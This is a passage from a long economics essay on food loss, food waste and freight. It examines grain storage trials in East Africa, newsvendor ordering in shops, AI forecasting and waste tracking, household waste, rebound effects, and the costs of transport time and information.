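| Reduction in storage losses | | 2.8 points (30%) | 6.7 points (73%) |
| Cost per household | | $33 | $57 |
| Net gain per household each season | | $9.63 | $33.87 |
| Estimated annual return | | 14% | 35% |

The course alone achieved about two fifths of the reduction from the course and bags together. Neither programme had a clear effect on the smaller losses between harvest and storage.

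The evidence for the course is weaker than the evidence for the bags. Farmers reported their own losses from memory, over a period of about ten months. The trained farmers were also not significantly more likely to adopt the practices from the course that Chegere and colleagues checked, such as harvesting on time, sorting the maize or disinfecting the store. They may have changed something the survey missed, or they may have felt they should report smaller losses after taking a course on reducing them. The bags could have biased farmers' reports in the same way, but they also stop insects in a well-understood way. Farmers who had them spent less on protecting their maize and sold it for about 6 percent more.

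The estimated return on the course is fragile too. About $6.80 of its $16 gross gain comes from a higher selling price, and that price difference could easily be due to chance. Without it, the course would not repay its cost within the five seasons that Chegere and colleagues assume its effects last. But their calculation uses smaller reductions in storage losses (1.9 and 5.6 points) than their main results (2.8 and 6.7 points). With the main results and the higher prices, the returns would be about 25 percent for the course and 42 percent for the course with bags.

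No group received bags without the course, so the trial cannot show how well the bags work on their own. Untrained farmers might do worse with them, because damp maize can rot in an airtight bag and a single rat hole breaks the seal. Lack of knowledge also kept farmers from using the bags, since only two of those in the first survey had heard of them. Some of the loss that seemed to come from a lack of equipment therefore also came from a lack of information, although farmers who knew about the bags still could not have bought them in the local shop.

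### When farmers already have pesticides

Airtight bags helped much less in western Ethiopia. In *Does access to improved grain storage technology increase farmers' welfare?*, Negede, De Groote and colleagues (2023) gave three free bags each to a randomly chosen half of 871 maize-growing households. Nearly all the recipients used them, but reported storage losses fell by only 0.3 percentage points, give or take about 1.1 points, from an average of about 8.5 percent. Farmers with bags stored maize for sale about two weeks longer, but their income from maize and their food security did not measurably improve.

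The main reason was probably that 92 percent of the farmers already used storage pesticides. Most relied on aluminium phosphide tablets, which release a gas that kills insects. Two tablets protect 100 kg of maize and cost about 10 US cents. This left little insect damage for the bags to prevent, and the remaining losses may have come from rats or other causes that the bags do little to stop.

Negede and colleagues also point out that three bags could hold less than a tenth of the average harvest. That explanation seems weaker, because farmers stored only about 18 percent of their harvest, or roughly 800 kg, and three bags could hold more than a third of that. If the bags had prevented all losses in the maize they held, average storage losses should have fallen by about 3 percentage points, ten times the measured drop.

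The recipients did value the bags. About 97 percent used them for maize their own families would eat, probably because the gas from the tablets is also highly toxic to people. Traders did not ask whether farmers had used pesticides, so untreated maize earned no higher price. A family that avoids a dangerous chemical is better off even if it loses as much maize as before, but neither GDP nor a food loss survey would record the improvement.

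Two Kenyan studies show how much the benefit of airtight bags depends on how farmers would otherwise store their maize. In *On-Farm Evaluation of Hermetic Technology Against Maize Storage Pests in Kenya* (2016), Likhayo, Bruce and colleagues report that maize stored for 270 days lost 32 percent of its weight in ordinary bags without insecticide and 1.8 percent in airtight ones. *Effectiveness and economics of hermetic bags for maize storage* (2016) compared 300 farmers who were given airtight bags with 300 who stored maize in their usual way. Negede and colleagues report that losses in that trial were 0.4 percent in the airtight bags and only 1.4 percent in ordinary ones, because Kenyan farmers tend to use insecticide.

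An airtight bag saved about 30 percentage points more grain than no protection, but only one point more than farmers' normal practice. The second figure is uncertain because a conference version of the trial by Ndegwa, De Groote and colleagues put the saving at 8.5 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the later numbers. Even so, estimating what new equipment would save requires comparing it with the cheapest method farmers already use, rather than with an unprotected heap of grain.

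### A demonstration and a bag in Uganda

A Ugandan trial tested how many people obtain useful equipment after seeing it demonstrated. *Does improved storage technology promote modern input use and food security?* (Omotilewa, Ricker-Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) surveyed about 1,200 households in 48 villages. A non-profit organisation demonstrated airtight bags in a randomly chosen half of the villages and invited everyone to attend. Ten of the 25 surveyed households in each of those villages then received one free bag.

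| | Households that later used an airtight bag |
|---|---|
| No demonstration in the village | 4.5% |
| Demonstration only | 12% |
| Demonstration and one free bag | 70% |

The demonstration raised use by about 7 percentage points, and some of those households may have got their bags from neighbours. Most farmers who learned about the bags did not use one. Recipients who left their free bag empty did so mainly because drought had ruined the harvest.

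Households that received a bag reported storage losses 2.2 to 2.5 percentage points lower than the others, a cut of about two thirds. That is suspiciously large, because the bag held 100 kg and the average household stored about 600 kg before the trial, so even a perfect bag would have protected only about a sixth of the maize. The drought left less maize to store, and farmers may have used the bag for the grain they planned to keep longest, which insects damage most. But part of the drop probably reflects what people thought they should report. The Tanzanian figures are more believable because the bags there could hold about two thirds of what a household stored.

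Households that received the bags were also about 10 percentage points more likely than others to plant hybrid maize in later seasons. The demonstration alone had no such effect. Hybrids yield more, but insects eat their softer kernels more easily in storage, so some farmers without safe storage had reason to choose a variety that yielded less and kept better. Omotilewa and colleagues could not detect any increase in yields in a drought year, but the change in planting suggests that better storage could raise production as well as save part of the existing crop. Food loss statistics would not measure that increase in production.

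### When information alone is enough

The information in these trials came from phone calls, trainers and demonstrations, not from AI, so the trials are better evidence of what people can do with good advice than of how good AI advice is. They suggest that AI could change the cost of advice more than its value. The Tanzanian course cost $33 per farmer, which paid for trainers, transport and organisation. If an AI system on a phone could give the same advice for $1, and farmers followed it equally well, the advice would pay for itself in the first season.

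The farmer would still gain only $9.63 a season, less than 1 percent of the average household's yearly income of $1,053. Cheaper advice could reach millions more farmers without increasing how much maize each one saves. A system that answered questions throughout the season might well do better than a two-hour course, but it would have to save more than twice as much maize as the course alone to match the course with bags. It could also recommend the bags, but that advice would help only if a nearby shop sold them and the farmer could afford them.

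Information alone is enough when people can act on it in time, with what they already have, and benefit from doing so. The fishing crews in Kerala met all of these conditions. If the nearest buyers had been a day away, the crews would have needed ice to keep the fish fresh, as well as phones.

Ethiopian farmers often don't meet these conditions when they decide when to sell. In the trial area, maize sold for 4.7 birr a kilogram in October and 6.4 birr in May, a rise of 36 percent. But 40 percent of farmers sold maize in the first month after harvest, and only 6 percent sold any in May. Prices usually rise between harvests, so the farmers almost certainly knew the pattern. However, about 40 percent of them had a loan to repay at harvest, and fewer than a third had access to small loans that might have let them wait. Farmers with debts due would still have had to repay them even if they had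 a more accurate price forecast. Negede and colleagues cite another trial in which farmers who received both credit and airtight bags stored 29 percent more maize than a comparison group, while farmers who received only the bags stored no more than usual.

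## Why shops and households throw food away, and what forecasting changes

A supermarket has most of what the Ethiopian farmers lacked, including storage, credit and a record of every sale. It still throws food away, and some of that waste is planned. The manager has to order tomorrow's fruit before knowing how much customers will buy, and running out can cost the shop more than having some left over.

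### The newsvendor problem

Economists named this problem after a newsvendor who buys papers in the morning and cannot sell them the next day. *Subscription-Based Inventory Planning for E-Grocery Retailing* (2024) defends using the same model for groceries that spoil quickly, such as meat, fruit and vegetables.

Suppose a shop buys trays of cut fruit for $3, sells them for $10 and throws out whatever remains at closing time. An extra tray always costs $3 but earns $10 only if somebody wants it, so ordering it pays as long as the chance of selling it is above 30 percent. The shop should therefore stop at the quantity that gives it a 30 percent chance of selling out and a 70 percent chance of having enough for everyone. The general rule, which *Dynamic Stochastic Inventory Management in E-Grocery Retailing* (2022) applies to online grocers, is

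chance of having enough = cost of a lost sale ÷ (cost of a lost sale + cost of a leftover)

Here a lost sale costs the shop its $7 margin and a leftover costs $3, which gives 7 ÷ 10.

How many trays this means depends on the accuracy of the forecast. Suppose demand averages 100 trays and the forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation, s, of 20 trays, so that demand falls between 80 and 120 on about two days in three. On a bell curve, 70 percent of outcomes lie below a point 0.52 standard deviations above the average. The height of the standard curve at that point is 0.35, and the two quantities are

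order = 100 + 0.52 × s

average leftovers = s × (0.7 × 0.52 + 0.35) = 0.71 × s

The shop orders about 110 trays and throws away about 14 on an average day. The table shows what happens when the forecast or the cost changes and the price stays at $10.

| Cost of a tray | Forecast error (s) | Trays ordered | Trays thrown away | Customers turned away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 20 | 110 | 14 | 4 |
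| $3 | 10 | 105 | 7 | 2 |
| $3 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| $8 | 20 | 83 | 2 | 19 |
| $1 | 20 | 126 | 27 | 1 |

Halving the forecast error halves the waste. The waste disappears only if the shop knows demand exactly or prepares each tray after a customer orders it. The shop could also cut waste by ordering less, but ordering only 60 trays would lower its average daily profit by a third, from about $630 to $420.

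If machines made the fruit much cheaper to supply and the price stayed at $10, the shop would throw away nearly twice as much, as the last row shows. But if competition lowered the price in proportion to the cost, the number of trays wasted would not change.

Forecast accuracy also has a limit. If thousands of shoppers decide independently whether to buy fruit, sales that average 100 will still vary with a standard deviation of about 10 (the square root of 100), even if the forecaster knows the average perfectly. So the second row of the table may be close to the best that a forecast can do unless the shop learns what individual customers plan to buy, for instance through advance orders. Small shops are worse off because their sales vary more relative to the average. For an item that sells four a day on average, the standard deviation is two, or half of average sales.

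### How much of a shop's waste is a mistake

Real shops sell some food that keeps for several days and often have to order it by the crate. ECR's *Managing Retail Food Waste & Markdowns*, a study that a retail industry group commissioned from Eindhoven University of Technology, takes both into account. The researchers used sales and waste records from 27 stores of three European chains between 2013 and 2015. They calculated the least a store could waste while meeting a given share of demand from the shelf, if it ordered sensibly and customers always took the oldest pack first.

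To meet 95 percent of demand, the stores had to waste food equal to at least 2.6 percent of demand. Meeting 98 percent raised the minimum to 4.5 percent. With illustrative costs for waste and lost sales, profit was highest when the stores met about 95 percent of demand. The researchers call a zero-waste policy "far from optimal".

The stores wasted about twice the minimum. On average, better ordering and handling could have prevented at most 48 percent of a store's waste without emptying its shelves, and possibly less, because some of the food was damaged and had not expired. But better forecasts could also lower the minimum itself, which the researchers calculated using the usual day-to-day swings in sales. Roughly, then, up to half of these stores' waste was an information loss, and much of the rest was a chosen loss given the crates and delivery times they had.

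Changing the crates and delivery times would also reduce waste a lot. In the model, one more day of shelf life cut waste by 42.8 percent, and sending stores single packs instead of full crates cut it by 32.5 percent. In one of the study's invented examples, a shop in Liverpool sells one tray of apples every two days but has to order four at a time. Each crate holds eight days' sales and the apples last eleven days, so a slow week leaves some unsold. Meeting about 95 percent of demand means wasting 11 percent of the apples. A perfect forecast of average sales would not help much. Warehouse staff could split the crates and send single trays, but that takes labour, which is presumably why the chains ship full crates.

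### Trials of AI ordering

*The Food Operating System* (Wolf, Harwood and Walkins, 2026), a review for the US non-profit ReFED, examines the use of AI to reduce food waste. A family foundation paid for the work, which draws on more than 40 interviews, many with companies that sell the technology. The review warns that much of the available evidence comes from these vendors. Afresh, which sells ordering software to grocers, says it prevents more than 200 million pounds of food loss a year. That is about 2.5 percent of the 3.98 million tons of surplus food that ReFED attributes to US shops in 2024.

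The largest trial with published results appears in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Reduce Food Waste in Grocery Retail* (2022), a case study from the Pacific Coast Collaborative, an alliance of governments on the west coast of North America. Two unnamed national chains used AI to order fresh produce in more than 1,300 stores, and waste per store fell by 14.8 percent on average. The alliance prepared the case study with the two AI vendors, Afresh and Shelf Engine, and describes no comparison group. One pilot lasted only eight weeks, and both took place between 2020 and 2022, when the pandemic was changing how people shopped. Some of the drop in waste may have come from shopping becoming more predictable again.

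Still, a reduction of this size is plausible. In the newsvendor model, it requires cutting forecast error by about 15 percent, a modest improvement on a produce manager's guess. But ReFED estimates that shops account for only 5.7 percent of US surplus food, so if every US shop cut its waste by 14.8 percent, the national total would fall by less than 1 percent.

Store managers often override the software. According to Wolf and colleagues, chains tend to judge managers more on full shelves than on waste, which gives managers a reason to order too much however good the forecast is. But some overrides make sense. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* found that managers moved orders from busy days to quiet ones and accounted for the labour of stocking shelves, which the automated system left out. A method that learned from the managers' changes then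 spread out the work better than either the original system or the managers.

### Selling food before it expires

Shops can also discount food as it ages. Suppose the fruit shop sells two thirds of its leftovers for $3 each at the end of the day. It then recovers $2 per leftover on average, so each leftover costs it only $1, and under the newsvendor rule it should stock more, about 123 trays. On an average day, 24 trays are left at closing time, and the shop sells 16 of them and throws away 8. That is nearly as good as halving the forecast error. But if the shop sold fewer than ten of the 24, it would waste more than it did without discounts.

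UC San Diego's *Dynamic Pricing Superior to Organic Waste Bans in Preventing Climate Change* reports the economist Robert Sanders's estimate that pricing bread by stock and age at 97 US supermarkets would cut waste by 21 percent and raise gross margins by 3 percent. Sanders also modelled a tenfold rise in landfill costs, from $32 to $320 a ton, and found that it would cut waste by only 4 percent, because $320 a ton is about 35 cents a kilogram, which is little compared with the profit on a loaf.

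These figures come from a model, and Sanders inferred the waste from sales, shelf lives and interviews rather than measuring it directly. INFORMS's *Smarter Shelf Strategy Can Boost Retail Profits and Cut Food Waste* (2026) reports a similar reduction, more than 20 percent, from changing how shops display and discount perishables, but it also relies on a simulation. Fewer than a quarter of US grocers use any dynamic pricing, although Sanders's results suggest they would profit from it. Either many grocers are making a mistake or the change has costs that the model leaves out, such as relabelling shelves or teaching customers to wait for discounts.

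### Tracking waste in kitchens

Restaurants, hotels and canteens also prepare food before they know who will come. A restaurant investor told Wolf and colleagues that the rule of thumb is to prepare 125 to 150 percent of expected sales. With a forecast error of 20 percent and ingredients that cost $3 a portion, preparing 125 percent makes sense if each customer turned away costs the restaurant about $25. Preparing that much could be reasonable if disappointed customers don't come back, or if the kitchen can use most of the surplus the next day.

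Companies that sell waste trackers to kitchens report some of the largest reductions in waste in the food industry. A typical tracker weighs and photographs what staff throw away, and software identifies the food. Leanpath says its clients typically halve their waste, Winnow reports an average cut of 53 percent, and KITRO reports 30 percent.

*Reducing food waste in the HORECA sector using AI-based waste-tracking devices* (2025) tested automatic trackers at five hotels, restaurants and caterers in Germany, Greece and Switzerland. The sites initially wasted 76 to 152 grams of food per meal. Four reduced their waste by 23 to 51 percent, while waste at the Swiss hotel rose by 13 percent. Wolf and colleagues attribute the rise to unpredictable demand during the pandemic, staff turnover and managers who paid little attention to the data. But the study compared each site only with its own past,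 so changes in demand, staffing or management could also have contributed to the reductions at the other four.

In a trial in school canteens, those that forecast attendance cut the food left on serving counters by 34 grams a portion. The reference canteens also cut theirs, by 11 grams, so about a third of the improvement might have happened without the forecasts. The remaining 23 grams is still a useful reduction.

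Recorded waste can also fall because staff log less of it. Leverenz, Flores and Eriksson, in *How accurate are food waste tracking systems?*, had staff at three care facilities and a hotel weigh their waste, then sent researchers to weigh it with the same equipment. Staff recorded roughly 30 percent less than the researchers did, although the menus and the number of guests stayed about the same. A kitchen that recorded everything in its first month and later missed that share would report a cut of roughly 30 percent without saving any food. Trackers that weigh the bin automatically should reduce this problem, because nobody has to remember to enter the waste.

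Leverenz and colleagues also cite earlier research on 735 food services that tracked their waste. Of these, 61 percent later reduced it, while the other 39 percent did not, despite having much the same information.

There is less evidence on AI forecasts in kitchens. *Report on Demonstration* (Strotmann, Gerwin and colleagues) describes an EU-funded trial at two German student canteens, where waste was 46 and 41 grams per serving at the start. The software predicted sales over the next few days better than the staff did. However, the canteens kept changing their menus at short notice, the developers never finished installing the system as planned, and nobody measured waste again.

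How much food a kitchen can save depends on how much it wasted to begin with. The Thünen Institute (2025) studied a German university canteen that wasted only 26 grams a meal. The canteen spent about €19,500 on five measures, but waste rose to 32 grams a meal, probably because the number of guests fluctuated. A hospital with 1,400 patients took seven measures, including smaller portions and staff training, and saved about 26,500 kg of food in six months, or roughly 100 grams per patient per day. That is about four times what the canteen had been wasting per meal.

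### Choices and mistakes at home

According to ReFED, US households produced 23.4 million tons of surplus food in 2024, nearly six times as much as shops. UNEP estimates that 19 percent of food worldwide is wasted after it reaches consumers, and households account for a large part of that.

A household faces its own newsvendor problem. Suppose a bag of salad costs $2, and the household would pay $6 to avoid a trip to the shop when it wants salad and has none. Buying the salad in advance makes sense if the chance of wanting it is more than one in three, so a sensible household could throw it away almost two times out of three. If the household's income doubled and it would pay $12 to avoid the trip, buying would make sense at a chance of only one in six. Economic growth could therefore increase household waste even if nobody became more careless.

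People also accept some waste in exchange for variety. Someone who buys apples, pears and grapes to have a choice later in the week accepts that some of the fruit may go soft. Similarly, most hosts would rather cook too much and throw some away than run out of food. Shoppers also choose waste when they buy a full loaf because it costs only slightly more than the half loaf they will eat, though they have little choice if the shop doesn't stock half loaves.

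Some household waste comes from mistakes, such as forgetting a bag of salad, buying a second one because nobody checked the refrigerator, or throwing out good yoghurt after misreading the date. A single purchase can also involve both a choice and a mistake. People who buy salad in case they cook on Wednesday accept the risk of wasting it, but they may also consistently overestimate how often they cook.

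One way to separate the two is to show people what they waste and see how much they cut back. Nofima, a Norwegian food research institute, asked two groups of families to track their dinner waste and gave one of them advice on using leftovers. After seven weeks, waste had fallen by 22 percent in the group that only tracked it and by 39 percent in the group that also got advice. After a year the difference had disappeared, and the two groups together wasted 29 percent less than at the start.

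If those figures are right, roughly a quarter of the waste was a mistake that families corrected once they saw it, and they knowingly accepted most of the rest. But the study had no control group, and families may have kept less careful records over time. Leverenz and colleagues cite research in which household diaries missed 7 to 40 percent of the waste that researchers found by sorting the rubbish.

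Prices also affect how much people throw away. ReFED estimates that US household food waste fell by almost 4 percent in 2024 as people adjusted to a long period of high food prices. Many of them evidently already knew how to waste less but had not found it worth the trouble.

AI could reduce that trouble. Cameras in a refrigerator can already list its contents, and software can suggest a dinner that uses up the spinach. Wolf and colleagues report that earlier products failed partly because they gave users too many chores. Mill, which makes a kitchen bin that analyses food scraps, says its customers put in 20 percent less after three or four months, but people who buy such a bin probably care about waste more than most. An assistant that ordered groceries and planned meals without being asked might do better, though a tired parent might still not cook the planned meal.

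### Labels, appearance and donations

Some food goes to waste because of rules. Pacific Coast Collaborative's case study attributes 49.4 percent of surplus food in US shops in 2019 to concerns about date labels. That figure probably exaggerates the harm from the labels themselves. Food that reaches its date unsold may still be good, but the shop may also have ordered too much of it, and the statistics do not separate waste caused by labels from waste caused by over-ordering.

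A "use by" date usually concerns safety and a "best before" date concerns quality. US federal law requires a date only on infant formula, so manufacturers set most of the others. They have reason to choose cautious dates, because customers blame them for stale food but not for food thrown away too early. ECR's study cites evidence that fixed expiry dates are rather cautious. In its model, food expires on the date on the label, so adding a day to a needlessly early date saves as much food as delivering it a day sooner. From July 2026, California bans "sell by" dates that shoppers can see, because these dates are meant for shop staff and lead customers to discard good food.

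Appearance standards are harder to remove by law. In 2009 the European Union scrapped its specific marketing standards for 26 kinds of fruit and vegetables, including its rules on bent cucumbers, but supermarkets could still set their own. An agricultural technologist whom Wolf and colleagues interviewed expects AI inspection to increase rejections at first, because it finds more defects, and to reduce them later as growers learn what causes the defects.

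Fear of lawsuits can discourage shops from giving food away. In the United States, the Bill Emerson Good Samaritan Food Donation Act of 1996 protects people who donate food in good faith unless they are grossly negligent, so the law should not be the main obstacle there. The head of FoodMaven, which resells surplus food, told Wolf and colleagues that the biggest challenge is speed, since somebody has to find a taker and move the food before it spoils. Software can find a taker quickly, but a manufacturer that sends an ageing batch to a discount shop may still owe a contractual penalty to the retailer that ordered it.

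The European Union has a binding target to cut food waste per person by 30 percent by 2030, according to Hospitality Net's *AI Food Waste Scale-Up KITRO Accelerates International Growth Amid New Regulatory Push*. Correcting mistakes and outdated rules could help meet it with little sacrifice from anyone. If that is not enough, countries will also have to reduce the waste that shops and households accept by choice, which means accepting emptier shelves, less variety or more trips to the shop.

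### When saved food makes food cheaper

Cutting food waste lowers food prices, because less spoilage on the way to market leaves more food for sale, and households that waste less need to buy less. The lower price then leads people to buy more, which economists call a rebound effect, so farmers don't cut production by the full amount of food saved.

Suppose households cut their waste and would buy 10 percent less food at the old price. Suppose also that each 1 percent fall in price makes people buy 0.5 percent more and farmers grow 0.3 percent less. The price then has to fall by 12.5 percent before supply matches demand, and purchases end up only 3.75 percent lower. The rebound has offset 62.5 percent of the original reduction. In general,

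share offset = response of buyers ÷ (response of buyers + response of farmers) = 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.3)

Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, and the University of Colorado Boulder made this kind of calculation for the whole world, using published estimates of how buyers and farmers respond to prices. They projected that extra consumption would offset 53 to 71 percent of the food loss and waste avoided. The US Department of Agriculture and the National Science Foundation funded the study (Bell, 2023, *Curbing waste improves global food security but has limited environmental benefits*).

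The calculation assumes that preventing waste costs nothing. If shops have to pay for software or cold rooms, prices fall less and the rebound is smaller. The calculation also leaves out whatever people do with the money they save on food, which could add to the environmental damage.

The rebound reduces the climate benefit of cutting waste, since farmers go on using most of the land and fuel that less waste might have saved. But it accounts for most of the gain in abundance, because people eat more or better food from the same farms. The study projects an extra 320 calories per person per day in sub-Saharan Africa, or 16 percent of the recommended intake, according to Anthropocene's *Research spoiler reducing food waste has unintended consequences* (2023). People in rich countries need the extra calories less and would probably waste some of them.

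## What distance and time cost in freight

Cheaper food in one country helps people in another only if someone can carry it there for less than the difference in price. The American Transportation Research Institute, which surveys US trucking firms, put the cost of running a truck in 2024 at $2.26 a mile. About $1.00 of that went to the driver's pay and benefits, $0.48 to fuel, and $0.78 to the truck, including repairs and insurance. Trucks ran empty for about a sixth of their miles.

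Suppose a grower sends 20 tonnes of tomatoes 500 miles at those rates. The truck then drives 100 miles empty to its next load. It also waits two hours at a dock, at $60 an hour. The broker who found the truck keeps 15 percent of the trucking price, and handling costs $150. The waiting, brokerage and handling charges are invented but ordinary.

| Part of the bill | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | $498 | 26% |
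| Truck | $392 | 21% |
| Broker (search and coordination) | $260 | 14% |
| Fuel | $240 | 13% |
| Empty miles | $226 | 12% |
| Loading and unloading | $150 | 8% |
| Waiting | $120 | 6% |
| Total | $1,886 | 100% |

With the same trucks and roads, better decisions could cut the freight bill by at most about a third, by eliminating empty miles, waiting and the broker's fee. The actual saving would be smaller, because some empty trips are unavoidable and somebody still has to check that an unknown trucker is honest and insured.

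### The iceberg model

Economists usually simplify all of this by imagining that part of the cargo melts on the way, an idea they credit to Paul Samuelson. Allen (2011), in *Information Frictions in Trade*, uses the standard form, in which a seller must ship τ (tau) units for one unit to arrive. If trade is competitive and everyone knows the prices,

price at the destination = τ × price at the origin

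share that melts = 1 − 1/τ

The tomatoes cost $94 a tonne to move. If they are worth $300 a tonne at the farm, they must sell for $394, so τ is 1.31 and 24 percent of the cargo "melts". The τ values for successive legs of a journey multiply, so 1.2 to the port and 1.1 across the sea make 1.32 overall.

The iceberg model treats freight as a proportional loss, but carriers mostly charge by weight, volume or distance. If robots cut the cost of growing tomatoes from $300 to $30 a tonne, the model implies that freight would fall to $9. But the truck would still cost $94 a tonne, so the delivered price would fall from $394 to $124, about a threefold drop from a tenfold cut in growing costs. Freight would then make up three quarters of the price. For cheap, heavy goods, freight therefore acts more like a weak link, which limits the delivered price more as production improves.

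### What a day in transit costs

A trader who borrows at 8 percent a year to buy goods and sells them 30 days later pays 0.66 percent of their value in interest (0.08 × 30/365), or about 0.02 percent a day. If interest were the only cost of time, hardly anyone would pay for air freight.

Hummels and Schaur (2013), in *Time as a Trade Barrier*, estimate that each day in transit costs 0.6 to 2.1 percent of a good's value. Even the low end is close to a month's interest on that value. They inferred this from the prices and market shares of air and sea freight in US imports. Suppose $100 of goods costs $4 to send by sea in 25 days, or $20 by air in one day. A buyer who finds the two equally attractive values the 24 days saved at $16, or 0.67 percent a day. *Revisiting Time as a Trade Barrier* (2019) instead compares trade between countries with the time their border procedures take, and finds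 that each extra day is equivalent to adding 0.82 percentage points to a tariff. That result comes mainly from the time spent preparing documents, so it may partly reflect the cost of the paperwork itself.

Most of the difference between 0.02 and 0.6 percent comes from problems that arise while goods are in transit, such as spoilage and changes in what customers want. Longer delays make demand harder to forecast. If the changes in demand from week to week are independent, the forecast error grows with the square root of the delay. A shop that orders four weeks ahead therefore has twice the error of one that orders a week ahead and, in the newsvendor model, twice the unsold stock.

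A late part can cost a manufacturer far more than its price, since a missing $5 gasket can stop an assembly line. Hummels and Schaur found that parts and components are the most time-sensitive goods. Sending them by sea is risky. In June 2026, only 62.6 percent of container ships arrived on schedule, and the late ones were 5.31 days late on average, according to Shipping Telegraph's *Container line schedule reliability drops to 62.6% in June* (2026). The average delay across all ships was about two days, but manufacturers have to order early or hold spare stock to keep production running through longer delays.

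Better forecasting would help most with unpredictable demand. It would help somewhat with late parts, since a factory that learns on Monday that Friday's ship will be late can change its schedule or fly in replacements. It would do little to prevent spoilage once the truck has left, and it would not reduce the interest on goods in transit.

The Hummels and Schaur range probably does not apply to most goods that travel by sea. A ship carrying 10,000 containers worth $50,000 each takes 17 days to sail 10,000 nautical miles at 24 knots. If it burns 250 tonnes of fuel a day at $600 a tonne, the fuel costs $2.6 million. At 16 knots the voyage takes nearly nine days longer, but the fuel costs only $1.2 million, because fuel use per mile rises with roughly the square of speed. The extra interest on the cargo is about $1 million, so slowing down roughly pays. If delay instead cost 0.6 percent of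 the cargo's value a day, the slower voyage would cost cargo owners $26 million to save $1.4 million in fuel. Many container ships built for about 24 knots nevertheless sail at 16 or less. This is partly because carriers pay for the fuel while cargo owners bear the delay, but owners who were losing $26 million would surely pay for a faster ship. It seems more likely that urgent goods mostly fly and that the goods left on ships can wait.

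### What the telegraph and the telephone changed

Hummels and Schaur measured the value of moving goods faster. Several other studies measure what happens when only the information moves faster.

*Real Effects of Information Frictions* (Steinwender 2018) studies the transatlantic telegraph cable, which began working on 28 July 1866 after nearly ten years of snapped cables and other failures. Before then, mail ships brought Liverpool cotton prices to New York merchants about ten working days late. The cable immediately cut the delay to 1.3 days. Steinwender collected prices, shipments, freight rates and news arrivals from newspapers for the year before and the year after the cable began working.

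The average gap between the two cities' prices fell 35 percent, from 2.56 to 1.65 pence a pound, and its variance fell 93 percent. Exports rose from 460 to 632 bales a day. Comparing one year with the next could mislead, particularly so soon after the American Civil War, but delays within each year provide similar evidence. Bad weather sometimes held up the mail ships, and the cable sometimes broke down. In both years, the price gap varied more when the latest news was older. Over the two years together, each additional day that news took to arrive was associated with a 23 percent rise in the variance of the price gap.

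Steinwender puts the gain at 8 percent of the value of American cotton exports. About three quarters of it came from shipping cotton in the right weeks, and the rest from shipping more. That is surprisingly large for a good that can be stored. Jensen had expected information to matter less for such goods than for the sardines of Kerala. Merchants can cover a shortage from their warehouses, but if they rely on old prices, they restock at the wrong time.

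The remaining gap of 1.65 pence was 14 percent of the New York price, compared with 16 percent before. The gap fell less as a percentage than in pence because cotton had become cheaper, while carriers and ports charged five sixths of transport costs by weight, regardless of its price. The gap still included freight, marine insurance, cartage, dock dues, weighing, storage and brokerage. Merchants also still had to guess what cotton would sell for when the ship arrived.

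Allen studied shipments of farm goods between regions of the Philippines from 1995 to 2009. In Allen's model, a farmer must pay a fixed cost to find out the price in another market. If that cost is 500 pesos and the farmer expects to gain one peso a kilogram by looking, someone with 300 kg to sell should take the local price, while someone with 2,000 kg should look elsewhere. Sales patterns in the data fit this model. Information and transport costs affect trade differently, because transport costs determine whether any rice moves between two places, while search costs also affect how many farmers find out that shipping it would be worthwhile.

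The published version of *Information Frictions in Trade* (Allen 2014) attributes roughly half of regional price differences to lack of information. The 2011 draft put the remaining transport cost at 36 percent of the value of the goods, about half the estimate from models without search costs. It also attributed 93 percent of the decline in trade over distance to farmers being less likely to look for distant buyers. These figures depend on the model, and the draft's may differ from the final ones. If they are roughly right, easier search would help small farmers most, since they have the least to sell per search.

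Mobile phones have modestly reduced differences in grain prices between markets. Aker (2010), in *Information from Markets Near and Far*, compared pairs of markets in Niger as mobile coverage spread between 2001 and 2006. Coverage reduced price differences by 10 to 16 percent, with larger reductions where transport was expensive. The remaining 84 percent or more may have come from bad roads, fuel, traders' margins or information that phones did not provide. The prices paid to farmers for millet and sorghum did not converge, although those for cowpeas, which spoil sooner, became somewhat steadier. Traders, who can compare several markets and own or hire trucks, seem to have gained more than farmers. Zant, in *Mobile Phones and Mozambique Traders*, finds a reduction of 10 to 13 percent for maize and links about half of it to the cost of finding transport.

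Allen's half and Aker's tenth are compatible because Allen estimates the total cost of missing information, while Aker measures how much of such a cost one technology, the mobile phone, removed. A phone helps a trader who already knows whom to call. An AI system that compared every market and every available truck might get closer to Allen's figure, at least where roads exist and buyers keep their word.

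### How long goods wait

The World Bank's *Logistics Performance Indicators 2.0*, which use tracking data from 2023 and 2024 instead of the older opinion survey, show that most of the unpredictability in freight arises while goods are standing still at ports, transshipment hubs and inland checkpoints. According to the World Bank's *Why smarter logistics are essential for trade growth and jobs*, an imported container leaves the port in under three days in the most efficient countries and takes more than three weeks in the least efficient. An extra 18 days costs 0.4 percent of the cargo's value in interest, but 11 percent at Hummels and Schaur's lower estimate of about 0.6 percent per day.

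PortCalls' *World Bank launches logistics performance evaluation tool* gives the extremes as 1.4 days in Gibraltar and 52.5 in Sudan, which was at war. About half of the world's containers change ships at least once, and each change adds about 18 days to the journey. Direct sailings would avoid this delay, but a small island cannot fill a large ship. The World Bank's list of causes for long port stays includes poor choice of which containers to inspect and agencies with separate procedures. These causes suggest that software could help, provided that customs officers are allowed to act on its results.

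In December 2024, container ships waited an average of 6.4 hours for a berth in developed countries and 10.9 hours in developing ones, according to the *Review of maritime transport 2025* from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency. Both waits were longer than a year earlier. In principle, better coordination could remove nearly all of this waiting, because a captain who knows when a berth will be free can slow down, arrive on time and save fuel.

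It would shorten the port call itself by less. Sea and Job reports figures for 2025 from VesselBot, a company that sells shipping data:

| | Hours at anchor | Hours at berth | Share of time spent at anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small feeder ships | 7.7 | 16.4 | 32% |
| Very large container ships | 3.9 | 34.2 | 10% |

FDD Global's *Shanghai Shipping Exchange released in December 2025 the average berthing time* reports that ships at 11 major ports outside China spent an average of 2.34 days in port. They were at berth for 1.84 of those days and spent the rest, about a fifth of the total, waiting and manoeuvring.

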